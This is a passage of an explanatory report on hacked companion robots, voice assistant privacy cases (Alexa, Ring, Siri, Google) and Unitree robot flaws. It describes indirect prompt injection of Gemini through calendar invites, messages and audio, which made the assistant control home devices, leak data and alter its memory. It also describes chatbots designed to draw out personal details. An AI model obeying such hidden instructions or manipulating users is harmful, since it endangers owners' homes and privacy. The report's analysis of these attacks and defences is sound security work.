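The warning about the car was what a parent would want. The vaccine answer was weaker, since the correct reply is no, but the robot did not repeat the false claim. Developers train language models to be careful with well-known dangers, and toy makers can add their own filters. Either could explain these answers.

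The robot's answers about vaccines and strangers don't show how well its safeguards would resist someone determined to remove them. TechSpot does not say whether Azdoufal had tried to make the robot lie about either subject. If he hadn't, the answers show only that the changes he made on other subjects did not spread to these two. A better test would try to override each safeguard and then ask every question many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

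The sexual commands are more revealing, because sexual content is one of the first things a company would be expected to block in a product that so many children use. The protections that may have produced the warning about the car did not block it here. They might work well enough when a curious child asks a rude question, but to guard against someone who can change the robot's memory and the way its model responds, the maker has to keep that person out of its servers.

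### One robot and 68,000

Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to Energize Lab's entire fleet at the same time. TechSpot presented this as established in its headline, writing that the company left all 68,000 robots "open to a remote takeover". But the published demonstration involved one robot, with its owner's help.

The claim is still plausible, because Azdoufal could read data from what seemed to be the whole fleet and had altered a robot that wasn't his. That is stronger evidence than he had for the Romo's cameras. But being able to read every record doesn't necessarily mean being able to change them all, and a company might notice thousands of changes even if it would miss one. Azdoufal could hardly have tested the claim fully without tampering with strangers' robots, many of which belonged to families with children.

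Nobody measured whether the altered robot could persuade anyone. Hollister knew that Azdoufal was going to interfere, and he was not going to start believing that the Earth is flat. His first recorded conversation with the robot lasted ten minutes, so he had no long attachment to it either. Lucy's case might be different, since she felt isolated and had evidently told her robot a good deal about herself. To find out, researchers would have to follow owners for weeks, some with altered robots and some without, and compare their beliefs at the beginning and the end. They would struggle to get ethical approval to do this without telling the owners. Experiments with chatbots have measured how far AI can change people's minds, but the results may not apply to a robot that someone has kept beside the bed for a year.

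The false claims were also crude. None of those reported seems to have drawn on anything the service had inferred about Hollister, and a wrong name would quickly show a real owner that something was wrong, so they were a poor test of covert influence. Azdoufal showed that an outsider could read intimate profiles and that an outsider could change a robot's words. Someone with both kinds of access would presumably be more dangerous than someone with either alone, but he did not test that. No criminal is publicly known to have used either kind of access to Eiliko.

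### Silence from the maker

TechSpot reports that Energize Lab won't answer questions about the exposed data. The company does respond to customers in its online shop, where it apologised to a buyer whose Eilik sometimes missed its wake words and directed him to its support team.

By early December 2026, Energize Lab did not appear to have announced a fix or a recall, and no regulator appeared to have announced an inquiry into Eiliko. The company may have repaired its servers quietly, but until it says so, owners can't tell whether strangers can still read their conversations. If a robot says something bizarre, they also have no good way to find out whether someone changed its words.

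Amazon did remove some AI toys from its website that December, but for other reasons. On 23 November, a coalition of more than 150 organisations and experts had written to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling such toys. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the campaign group Fairplay as saying that by 2 December Amazon was "far along" in removing most of them. eBay had not done the same.

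*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight brands whose toys Amazon removed, including Miko and Curio. Energize Lab is not on the list, and AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. Walmart told Giella that it similarly blocks AI-powered and connected toys marketed to children if they don't meet its certification requirements.

Marketing is a poor guide to who uses a product like Eiliko. A shop could reasonably list a charm that clips onto a bag as a gadget for adults, while the charm's maker holds tens of thousands of children's profiles. In January 2027 California will ban the sale of certain chatbot toys intended for children, and New York will do the same in February, so makers will have a reason to say their robots are meant for older users.

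Amazon says it now has to approve AI toy brands in advance and that they must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the approval would work. If it relies mainly on talking to the toys, it will catch products like the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that NBC News easily coaxed into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail. But it could well miss Eiliko's main weakness, which is that someone outside the room can change what the robot says. Eiliko gave its worst replies in The Verge's tests after it had been changed this way, and a tester might spend a week with an unaltered one and hear nothing worse than a vague answer about vaccines.

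## Voice assistants: Alexa, Ring and Gemini

Voice assistants are far more common than desktop robots such as Eiliko. By 2023 Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo speakers, which run its assistant, Alexa. Apple has Siri, and Google is replacing its Assistant with Gemini, which is built on a large language model.

The makers of these products may keep recordings too long and let too many staff open them. Separately, an outsider may get the assistant to follow their commands. Weak controls at Ring, Amazon's camera company, let both staff and intruders harm people. The evidence that outsiders can command an assistant comes from researchers' demonstrations.

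### Alexa: the transcripts parents couldn't delete

When someone says the wake word, an Echo records the request and Amazon saves it as both audio and text. In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over how it handled these files, particularly children's, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred the matter to the Department of Justice. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon broke COPPA, a law that stops companies from keeping young children's data longer than they reasonably need it.

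More than 800,000 children under 13 had Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. Amazon kept their recordings forever by default, even if a child had not used the profile for years. Amazon said it needed the recordings to answer children's requests, let parents review them and improve its speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. It added that children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa.

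Amazon told parents they could delete the recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, it deleted only the audio and kept the transcripts, which it continued to use to improve Alexa. Parents had no way of knowing this, because the transcripts disappeared from their screens along with the play button.

Amazon also failed to delete some users' location data when they asked. It discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding more failures in early 2022. This suggests the company had lost track of its copies of the data, even though its employees regularly used the undeleted data to improve Alexa.

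From August 2018 to September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' voice recordings. About half of them didn't need it for their work, and many didn't work on Alexa products. In this part of the case, the government did not accuse any of these employees of listening for their own purposes.

Amazon settled, so no court tested the allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the order requires Amazon to delete children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep them. Tessa Gorman, a federal prosecutor, said some parents might want the recordings for sentimental reasons, but the choice should be theirs. The settlement terms announced by the FTC also bar Amazon from using recordings to create or improve products once someone has asked for those recordings to be deleted.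 That ban probably matters more to Amazon than the $25 million penalty, an amount it took in as revenue about every 35 minutes.

### Ring: staff who could open every video

Amazon bought Ring, which sells doorbells and home security cameras, in February 2018. The cameras have microphones and speakers, though they aren't voice assistants, and many customers put them in bedrooms or use them as baby monitors. The FTC sued Ring on the same day the government sued Amazon over Alexa. Ring later settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

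The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos until September 2017, and could download and share them freely until July 2017. Some needed a few videos for their work, but an engineer improving an outdoor floodlight camera, for example, could also watch videos of people in their bedrooms.

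Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often spent an hour or more a day watching. A female colleague noticed and reported him. Her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the matter further only after noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls". Ring then fired him.

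Ring narrowed access somewhat, but the misuse continued. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. In May another employee gave information about a customer's videos to her ex-husband.

Ring learned of all these incidents because people reported them. The FTC said Ring had "no idea" how often employees and contractors had misused their access, because until February 2019 it did not properly monitor what they opened. Before the colleague's report in August 2017, Ring could truthfully have said it had no evidence of this employee's spying.

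### Intruders who talked back

Outsiders got into Ring accounts by guessing passwords or credential stuffing, the method Ecovacs blamed for its hijacked vacuums. Ring should have expected this, because criminals had used credential stuffing against its customers in 2017 and 2018, and researchers had sent it four reports about weak protection against repeated login attempts. According to an internal document from 2019, Ring allowed thousands of attempts per second from a single internet address, when about six a day would have been appropriate.

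In May 2019 Ring began offering two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Fewer than 2% of customers turned it on that year. The FTC blamed Ring for doing little to encourage its use.

Between January 2019 and March 2020, intruders got into the accounts of about 55,000 American Ring customers. The FTC said in its press release that they had accessed videos, live streams and profiles belonging to all of these customers. In its complaint, however, it said that intruders took a further step after getting in, such as opening a video or viewing a profile, in at least 910 accounts, or about one in 60. The true number could be higher, but the evidence doesn't show that intruders watched all 55,000 households.

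The 910 accounts controlled about 1,250 devices. Ring sold relatively few devices marketed for indoor use, but they made up roughly 40% of this total, so the intruders evidently preferred to see inside homes. In at least 20 cases, they kept their access for more than a month.

Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to abuse people. They shouted racist slurs at children and cursed at women in bed. One sexually propositioned and threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. Another told a woman that he had killed her mother and that she would die that night. An intruder taunted a girl in the bedroom she shared with her siblings, and she became so afraid of the room that she needed therapy.

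One intruder, who could see into a family's home and might have known where it was, threatened them with physical harm unless they paid a ransom in bitcoin. The FTC did not say whether they paid. Unlike the Cellmate attacker, this intruder did not offer to return control of a device, and the FTC mentions no threat to publish footage.

The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023) gave Ring 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its workers had reviewed and labelled for research. Ring also had to delete any AI models it had developed from them, unless its chief executive swore that this was technically infeasible. For 20 years, Ring must limit which recordings its staff can watch and must log each time they open one. It must also require strong passwords and offer two-factor authentication.

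Ring paid $5.8 million, and in April 2024 the FTC sent refunds averaging about $48 to 117,044 customers who had owned certain cameras during periods of possible unauthorised access. Families terrorised by an intruder apparently got no more than customers whose cameras were never accessed.

### Apple and Google: paying for accidental recordings

Even if a company's staff behave perfectly, its voice assistant can record a conversation by mistake. The assistant has to listen for its wake word all the time, and it sometimes mistakes other sounds for it. Google calls this a "false accept". Customers have sued both Apple and Google over such recordings.

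Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a privacy class action over Siri. The settlement covered Siri devices owned between September 2014 and the end of 2024, including HomePod speakers, phones and watches, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*. Claimants could get up to $20 each for as many as five devices. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple might have to pay about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. The settlement was roughly 6% of that amount. The court gave final approval in October 2025, and payments began in January 2026 after an appeal briefly delayed them, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

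In a lawsuit that began in 2019, plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" and that the company sent some of these recordings to outside contractors. They also accused Google of using private conversations to target advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement leaves the advertising claim unresolved.

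*Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge approved Google's $68 million Assistant privacy settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect $18 to $56, while people claiming for accidental recordings can expect $2 to $10. That seems backwards for a privacy case, and it is the opposite of the We-Vibe settlement, which paid app users far more than people who had only bought a toy.

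This is probably because the buyers had a stronger legal position. In 2022 the judge allowed them to sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to allow a group lawsuit over accidental recordings. As of 19 October, nobody could receive any money until the court entered a final judgment.

### Outsiders: from rogue apps to prompt injection

An outsider could try to misuse an older smart speaker through a malicious app. In 2019 Security Research Labs, a German security firm, demonstrated this with voice apps for Alexa and Google Home that had passed Amazon's and Google's reviews. Some kept listening after the user thought they had closed, and others asked for the user's password. Both methods depended on the user choosing to open the app. The firm told Amazon and Google, which removed the apps and said they were changing their review processes.

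Newer assistants can be vulnerable even without a malicious app because they read material that other people send. If an owner asks Gemini what is on today, it fetches the calendar entries and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model receives everything as text and can't reliably distinguish the owner's request from an instruction hidden in a calendar entry, so it may carry out the hidden instruction.

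This is prompt injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes it as indirect when the instructions are hidden in outside material such as an email, a document or an invitation. The attacker doesn't need to log in to the owner's account, because the assistant is already logged in and can use whatever the owner has connected to it. The strong passwords and two-factor authentication that would have protected Ring's customers therefore don't help.

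### The invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested whether hidden instructions could manipulate the public version of Gemini. They sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents containing the instructions to their own accounts, then asked Gemini ordinary questions, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini responded by opening the windows in an apartment, turning on the boiler and switching on the lights.

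In other tests, Gemini started a Zoom call that showed the owner on video, revealed the phone's approximate location, passed on details of emails and meetings, and deleted a calendar event. In one test, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis and told the user to die. Hearing that from a familiar device could be frightening, much like the false story about a car accident that Azdoufal made an Eiliko tell.

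The researchers listed 14 possible outcomes and rated ten of them as high risk or worse. For three of the 14 (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading worm), the paper relies on inference or earlier work by others rather than a new experiment. The researchers' ratings also depend on their own scoring system. For example, they rated opening the windows as critical because it might let in a burglar or allow someone to photograph the owner, which is reasonable for a ground-floor apartment but less so for one on the tenth floor.

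An attacker needed only the owner's email address and moderate computer skills. The owner's settings determined whether an unexpected invitation reached the calendar, and one from someone who had already been in contact with the owner was more likely to get through. Nassi and colleagues therefore considered bosses, spouses and former friends as well as strangers. A former partner would also be more likely to know which devices in the home were connected and when the owner was out.

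### Google's defences and the next way in

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to deal with them, met the researchers in March and introduced new defences before the public presentation in August. Coordinated disclosure worked much as it should here, whereas Lovense and SharkNinja delayed. Google thanked the researchers but described their techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to turn on a real boiler.

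Google described five defences in June 2025:

- Software trained to recognise hidden instructions filters them out before Gemini answers.
- Additional reminders tell Gemini to stick to what the user asked for.
- Gemini removes suspicious links and doesn't load images from outside addresses.
- Some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, require the user's confirmation.
- Users see a notice when Google has blocked an attack.

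Unlike the filters, confirmation can work even when Gemini fails to detect an attack. If an assistant asks whether to open the windows when its owner has only asked about meetings, the owner can say no. But people who have to confirm every change to the lights will probably start agreeing without listening, so Google has to choose which actions are risky enough to justify the interruption.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences would make the attacks unlikely and reduce every risk to medium or below. They thought an attacker would need expert knowledge, expensive computers and months of work to get past these defences. They reassessed the risks on paper without running new attacks, and the defences they considered weren't identical to Google's.

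By August 2025 Google said it had fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025). That month SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, reported another attack. The hidden instructions arrived in ordinary messages, through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and took effect when the owner asked Gemini to read out notifications. The researchers could again control home devices and start video calls. They could also alter Gemini's long-term memory, so the effects could outlast a single conversation.

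Google fixed this flaw in mid-November 2025, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* notes that the risk was greatest when people used the assistant hands-free, for example while driving. People who are listening rather than looking at the screen are less likely to notice anything suspicious in a message.

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now uses people and automated systems to search for new attacks, generates variations of each one and retrains its defences on them. It can also block an urgent threat by changing its rules, without waiting to retrain a model. Gavish says this has made attacks less successful but gives no figures.

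Repeated testing is necessary because attackers can learn from failed attempts. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025, attacks that adapted to the defences of an older model, Gemini 2.0, succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. Google has since released several newer models, so that result is a poor guide to how often an attack would work today.

Filters for emails and messages also can't stop instructions that arrive as sound. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which researchers mixed hostile speech with a user's request. In one, the user wanted the air conditioning turned up, and the AI agent switched off the burglar alarm instead. This was one of several examples chosen to illustrate serious failures, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. It also doesn't show that a speaker on sale today would make the same mistake in a noisy living room.

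None of these accounts of prompt injection describes a criminal controlling a stranger's home this way. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes a description of such attacks as "exceedingly rare". They may also be hard for victims to recognise. Someone who came home to an open window might blame a relative or a faulty switch, and would have little reason to check old calendar invitations. Nassi and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants tell users about every action they take and let them reverse it.

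Owners can reduce the risk by disconnecting anything they don't need the assistant to control, such as windows or an alarm. Nassi and colleagues encourage this but don't think makers should rely on it, because most people aren't security experts and may not understand what they have allowed an assistant to do.

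## Humanoid and social robots: from Pepper to Unitree

An intruder who controls a voice assistant can act only through whatever its owner has connected to it, such as a boiler or a window, while one who controls a robot with arms, legs or wheels can make it move. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly taken control of such robots, from small social robots to full-size humanoids, but there is little sign so far that criminals have done the same. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes an 89-study review that reported no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid.

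### Nearly 50 flaws from a quick look

In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) of the American security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots. Their survey included industrial arms as well as robots for homes and businesses, such as Pepper and NAO from Japan's SoftBank and the Alpha robots from China's UBTECH.

Most of the robots sent information unencrypted or with weak encryption. Some accepted commands without a password, and most did not properly check whether someone was allowed to install software. Some phone apps sent the owner's location to remote servers without consent. Cerrudo and Apa thought one cause was that many robots begin as research projects. A laboratory prototype needs few protections, but companies were selling the finished product without adding any.

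The pair did not have access to every robot, so they often examined the apps and internal software instead. They said this made no difference to their results. That claim is reasonable for a missing password, which shows up in the software, but less so for physical harm, which also depends on a robot's weight and motors. They also said the survey was not a deep audit, so the robots probably had more flaws than the pair counted.

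They warned that a hacked home robot could spy on a family, injure a pet or tell a voice assistant to unlock the front door. They expected similar problems in healthcare robots but did not test any.

That August IOActive published the technical details and a video of a small robot stabbing a tomato with a screwdriver. Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) identifies the robot as a NAO, while Engadget (2017) says it was an Alpha 2. IOActive asked people to imagine an infant in place of the tomato. But home robots are much weaker than the industrial arms, which IOActive said could fracture a skull even at low speed. Surveillance was the more credible danger for a family with a NAO, because IOActive found that an intruder could secretly record audio and video and send the recordings elsewhere.

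IOActive had contacted the makers in January. Rethink Robotics, which made industrial robots, appeared to have fixed its main problems by February, according to IOActive (2017), so a quick fix was possible. It is less clear whether SoftBank had fixed its robots. On 22 August, Fortune reported that SoftBank had promised IOActive repairs but released none, while Engadget reported that SoftBank said it had patched the flaws.

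### Holding a robot hostage

In March 2018 Cerrudo and Apa used flaws from their earlier research to infect a NAO robot with ransomware, software that makes something unusable until the victim pays. NAO shares an operating system with Pepper. IOActive (2018) said an infected robot could stop working, swear, show pornography on its display or move violently. IOActive still knew of no fix from SoftBank, which had sold more than 30,000 NAO and Pepper robots.

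This was a demonstration, and nobody demanded money from a real owner. An attacker needed access to the robot's Wi-Fi network, according to GantNews' *Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (2018). Access is easier to get in a shop that connects its robot to the customers' Wi-Fi than in a private home with a decent password.

Ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminal demands payment to decrypt them. Anyone with a recent backup can wipe the computer, restore the files and refuse to pay. But a backup is little use to a robot's owner who cannot reinstall clean software. TechSpective's *Inner Circle Podcast* (2018) quotes IOActive as saying that many robots offered no simple factory reset. When IOActive's own robot began to malfunction, the firm had to ship it to the United States, wait a couple of weeks and pay the customs costs.

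The attacker's leverage therefore comes from the time and cost of repair, and the maker largely determines both. If owners could restore a robot in ten minutes by holding down a button, few would pay a ransom. IOActive was thinking mainly of businesses, which lose money while a robot stands idle. A family loses less and has little reason to pay more than the price of a replacement, although the Cellmate attacker demanded more than that.

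Attachment might make an owner more willing to pay a ransom. If a widower's companion robot stored the record of their conversations only on the machine, he might pay rather than start again with a replacement. IOActive did not study this. He could stop a hijacked robot from frightening him by switching it off or removing its battery, but that would do nothing about recordings someone had already copied.

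### The same faults nine years later

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer test conducted with the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics. The researchers gave an AI agent three consumer robots to examine and told it only the products' names. The agent looked for weaknesses and built its own attacks. People guided it and intervened when a test reached a maker's servers.

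The agent found 38 flaws in a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton, and the researchers rated 16 of them critical. Through one lawnmower, the agent reached the manufacturer's back end, where it counted 267 connected machines and confirmed that it could command any of them. People wear the exoskeleton, though it isn't a talking companion, and someone up to 70 metres away could operate its motors without permission.

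IOActive had found the same kinds of fault in 2017 in robots from other makers, including SoftBank and UBTECH. These faults included missing passwords and updates that a robot installed without checking where they came from. The comparison shows that newer companies were repeating old mistakes, but not that SoftBank or UBTECH had failed to improve.

The bigger change was that finding them took less work. IOActive estimated that tracing the route from one lawnmower to the whole fleet would have taken a team days in 2017. It concluded that the need for specialist knowledge, once a barrier to attackers, "no longer exists", which goes too far because specialists supervised the agent. Both companies also sell robot security services, so they gain from alarm about robots. But the agent, which Alias Robotics has made freely available, did much of the analysis that experts used to do by hand.

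All three makers received the findings. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

### Go1: a backdoor or bad design?

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes both robot dogs and humanoids. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that its Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not told owners about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that anyone who found the service's web interface could see where the dogs were. If a dog was online, they could watch through its camera without logging in, and they could control it if the owner had never changed the factory password.

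Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robot dogs. They also found that dogs at several American universities, including MIT and Princeton, could have been vulnerable at some point.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, called the service "intentional". Makris was less certain and told Axios it could have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Unitree blamed hackers, saying they had illegally obtained a management key for the service, which another company ran. It said it had shut the service down, that many robots had something similar, and that its newer models were unaffected.

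This was a backdoor only if someone at Unitree meant to keep secret access. Examining a Go1 can't settle that, because the software would look much the same either way, but internal emails or records of who had used the service might. The service let in anyone who found it, and a spy would normally want to keep other people out, so carelessness seems somewhat more likely, though a careless spy is also possible.

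Unitree's explanation is incomplete because a stolen key doesn't explain why strangers could watch live video without logging in, or why the company had not disclosed the service. Unitree also said that the hackers had used the key to change data and programs on users' machines. If it meant customers' robot dogs, this was a real attack, but it may have meant only the two researchers' tests on their own dogs.

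### What the G1 sends home

Makris and Finisterre next joined an Alias Robotics study of the G1, Unitree's humanoid. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes what the robot sent to Unitree's servers during a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes, equivalent to a page or two of plain text. The reports covered the battery, the robot's posture, the force and temperature in each joint, and which functions were running, including voice and vision.

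This information could show when someone was using the robot, but it is far less intimate than a recording. But the G1 also has microphones, a camera and a laser scanner that maps its surroundings, and the researchers saw software that could stream video to the cloud. They acknowledged that their limited inspection could not confirm that the robot was sending sound, pictures or maps to Unitree.

Others have been less careful. In the abstract of the longer report, Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmitted. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by the security company Recorded Future, likewise presents the secret transmission of audio and video as an established finding.

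The question is still open, partly because the study's own figures are inconsistent. It gives the traffic on the main connection as about 1.03 megabits per second. At that rate the robot would send nearly 39 megabytes every five minutes, more than 8,000 times the size of one report and enough for compressed video. Either the measurement included something else or the robot was sending data that the researchers did not decode. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A longer recording, with someone talking and moving in front of the robot for part of it, could help show which explanation is right.

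There is better evidence that people nearby could eavesdrop through the G1. The robot sends sound and video between its components unencrypted, and the study found that someone on the same local network, such as a flatmate, could collect them.

The researchers nevertheless called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. A table in the study lists it as having no secret keys built into its software, although the text describes keys that every unit shares. The text is more convincing because it explains how the researchers found those keys.

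### Two robots in one room

The shared keys contributed to a flaw that Makris and Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1 and the Go2 robot dog. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports their warning that the infection could spread as a worm, with one robot finding others nearby and taking them over without human help.

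The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists a demonstration but no known criminal use. It also classifies the attack as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about a worm. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* advised owners to disable Bluetooth because there was no official fix.

That winter, three researchers told a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that a fault in Unitree's cloud had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the club's published programme. For a household this is more worrying than a Bluetooth flaw, because the attacker could be in another country. In February 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added a weakness in how Unitree protected its software updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) says that an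 outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine, and that the problem appeared to affect everything Unitree was then selling.

On 27 August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more flaws, both in the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the standard G1. Either could give an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. One attack worked over a network and the other began over Bluetooth. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record of the Bluetooth flaw from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists software versions up to 1.5.2 as affected.

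The Bluetooth attack required a secret key specific to the robot, apparently an improvement on one key for every robot. But an authorisation fault meant that Unitree's cloud gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

Unitree added the missing check in July, before Laflamme published. Since then an attacker has needed either an account already linked to the robot or a copy of its key. That excludes most strangers, though perhaps not a former partner whose account is still linked. Fixing the robot's own software took longer. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed either flaw. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself, according to Modern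 Robotics & A.I. Laflamme praised Unitree's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards.

Laflamme also called the attack "wormable". His test on two G1s in one room showed that it can pass from one robot to another, but not that it would keep spreading through dozens of robots with different software, some of them switched off or behind walls. The July repair broke the exact method he had demonstrated. Each new infection needed another key from Unitree's cloud, so the company could stop the spread for every robot at once.

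A worm also needs another vulnerable robot within range. A G1 will seldom have one nearby in a flat, but may have several in the same room at a university laboratory or trade fair. Recorded Future describes demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, in which attacks also spread to nearby robots, including some that weren't in use. Researchers staged these demonstrations too, and none of these accounts describes a worm spreading among customers' robots.

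### What a count of flaws can tell a household

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first results:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
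| Robot-specific, attackable over a network with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific, with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific, with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first figure counts published flaws, not the share of robots that someone could hack from outside, and most of the records don't concern robots specifically. The number of machines affected also varies from record to record. The Shark fault potentially affected hundreds of thousands of vacuums, while another record might concern a robot that only a few laboratories own.

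Vulnerability counts also depend on who does the research and what they include. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had already classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, about four times the number of robot-specific records in the new database. The total number of known flaws can't have fallen by three-quarters in six years, so the two counts must use different rules. Unitree appears often in this research partly because several teams have chosen to study its robots. A maker whose products nobody has examined will have no recorded vulnerabilities, even if its security is poor.

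A published flaw does not mean that anyone has attacked a home. Only about 5–7% of published software flaws are exploited, according to SANS (2026), a security training organisation. That figure covers software in general, and the rate for robots may be higher or lower. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that Laflamme's Bluetooth flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. This is mildly reassuring, though attacks can go unnoticed.

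The safety figure needs similar care because, as the Community stresses, the 81 records reflect its own judgement of what could happen, not proven attacks. VicOne, a security firm that helped build the database, also sells protection for robots. Such judgements are still needed, because ordinary severity scores can miss physical harm. A score based on the software alone would not reflect that the same flaw is more dangerous in a machine that can fall on a toddler than in one that only cleans windows. For this reason, IOActive helped develop a separate scoring system for robots in 2018.

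To estimate the risk in homes, researchers would also need to know how many of the affected robots people own, how many have been patched, and how often attackers try to break into them. Manufacturers hold much of this information. The database is more useful for showing which protections are missing. In about two-thirds of the robot-specific records, an attacker needed neither a login nor a mistake by the user, so better passwords and more caution would not have been enough to prevent an attack.

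## Experiments on drawing out secrets and changing minds

The best evidence of what a hijacked robot could get its owner to say or do comes from experiments in which researchers built prying chatbots, argumentative chatbots and robots that made odd requests, then counted how many people went along with them. Most of these experiments took place on a screen, and none tested children. Databases of security flaws show only whether an intruder could take control of a robot, and there is no public record of a criminal trying to manipulate an owner through one. Sammy Azdoufal made an Eiliko insist that the Earth was flat, but its owner was expecting interference.

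### Chatbots that pry

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much personal information people would reveal to a chatbot built to collect it. In the study, led from King's College London and presented at the USENIX Security conference, the researchers randomly assigned 502 adults to chatbots with four different styles. An ordinary one just talked. A blunt one kept asking for personal details. A helpful one answered the person's question before asking for details. A sympathetic one did the same and responded warmly to what people said about themselves. Participants could talk about anything they liked. They learned the real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

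The blunt and helpful chatbots collected the most details, with no significant difference between them. The sympathetic one collected fewer, but clearly more than the ordinary chatbot, which seldom asked for any. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call the sympathetic style the "clear winner". People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and thought it less of a privacy risk than the blunt and helpful ones. They also seemed to lie to it less.

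The researchers checked some participants' answers against their recruitment records. Of the 40 people they caught giving false details, 33 had talked to the blunt or helpful chatbot and four to the sympathetic one. This may overstate the difference, because people who answer more questions have more chances to lie. But the participants' comments fit the same pattern. One said that talking to the blunt chatbot felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic one, although a few found its stories about other people fake.

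The most dangerous style therefore depends on what the person behind it wants. A false name is useless to a blackmailer, who would do better with a few true details than with a long list of half-invented ones.

More than 90% of people who talked to a prying chatbot gave personal details, but only 24% did when the researchers used a form to request them in return for a more personalised chat.

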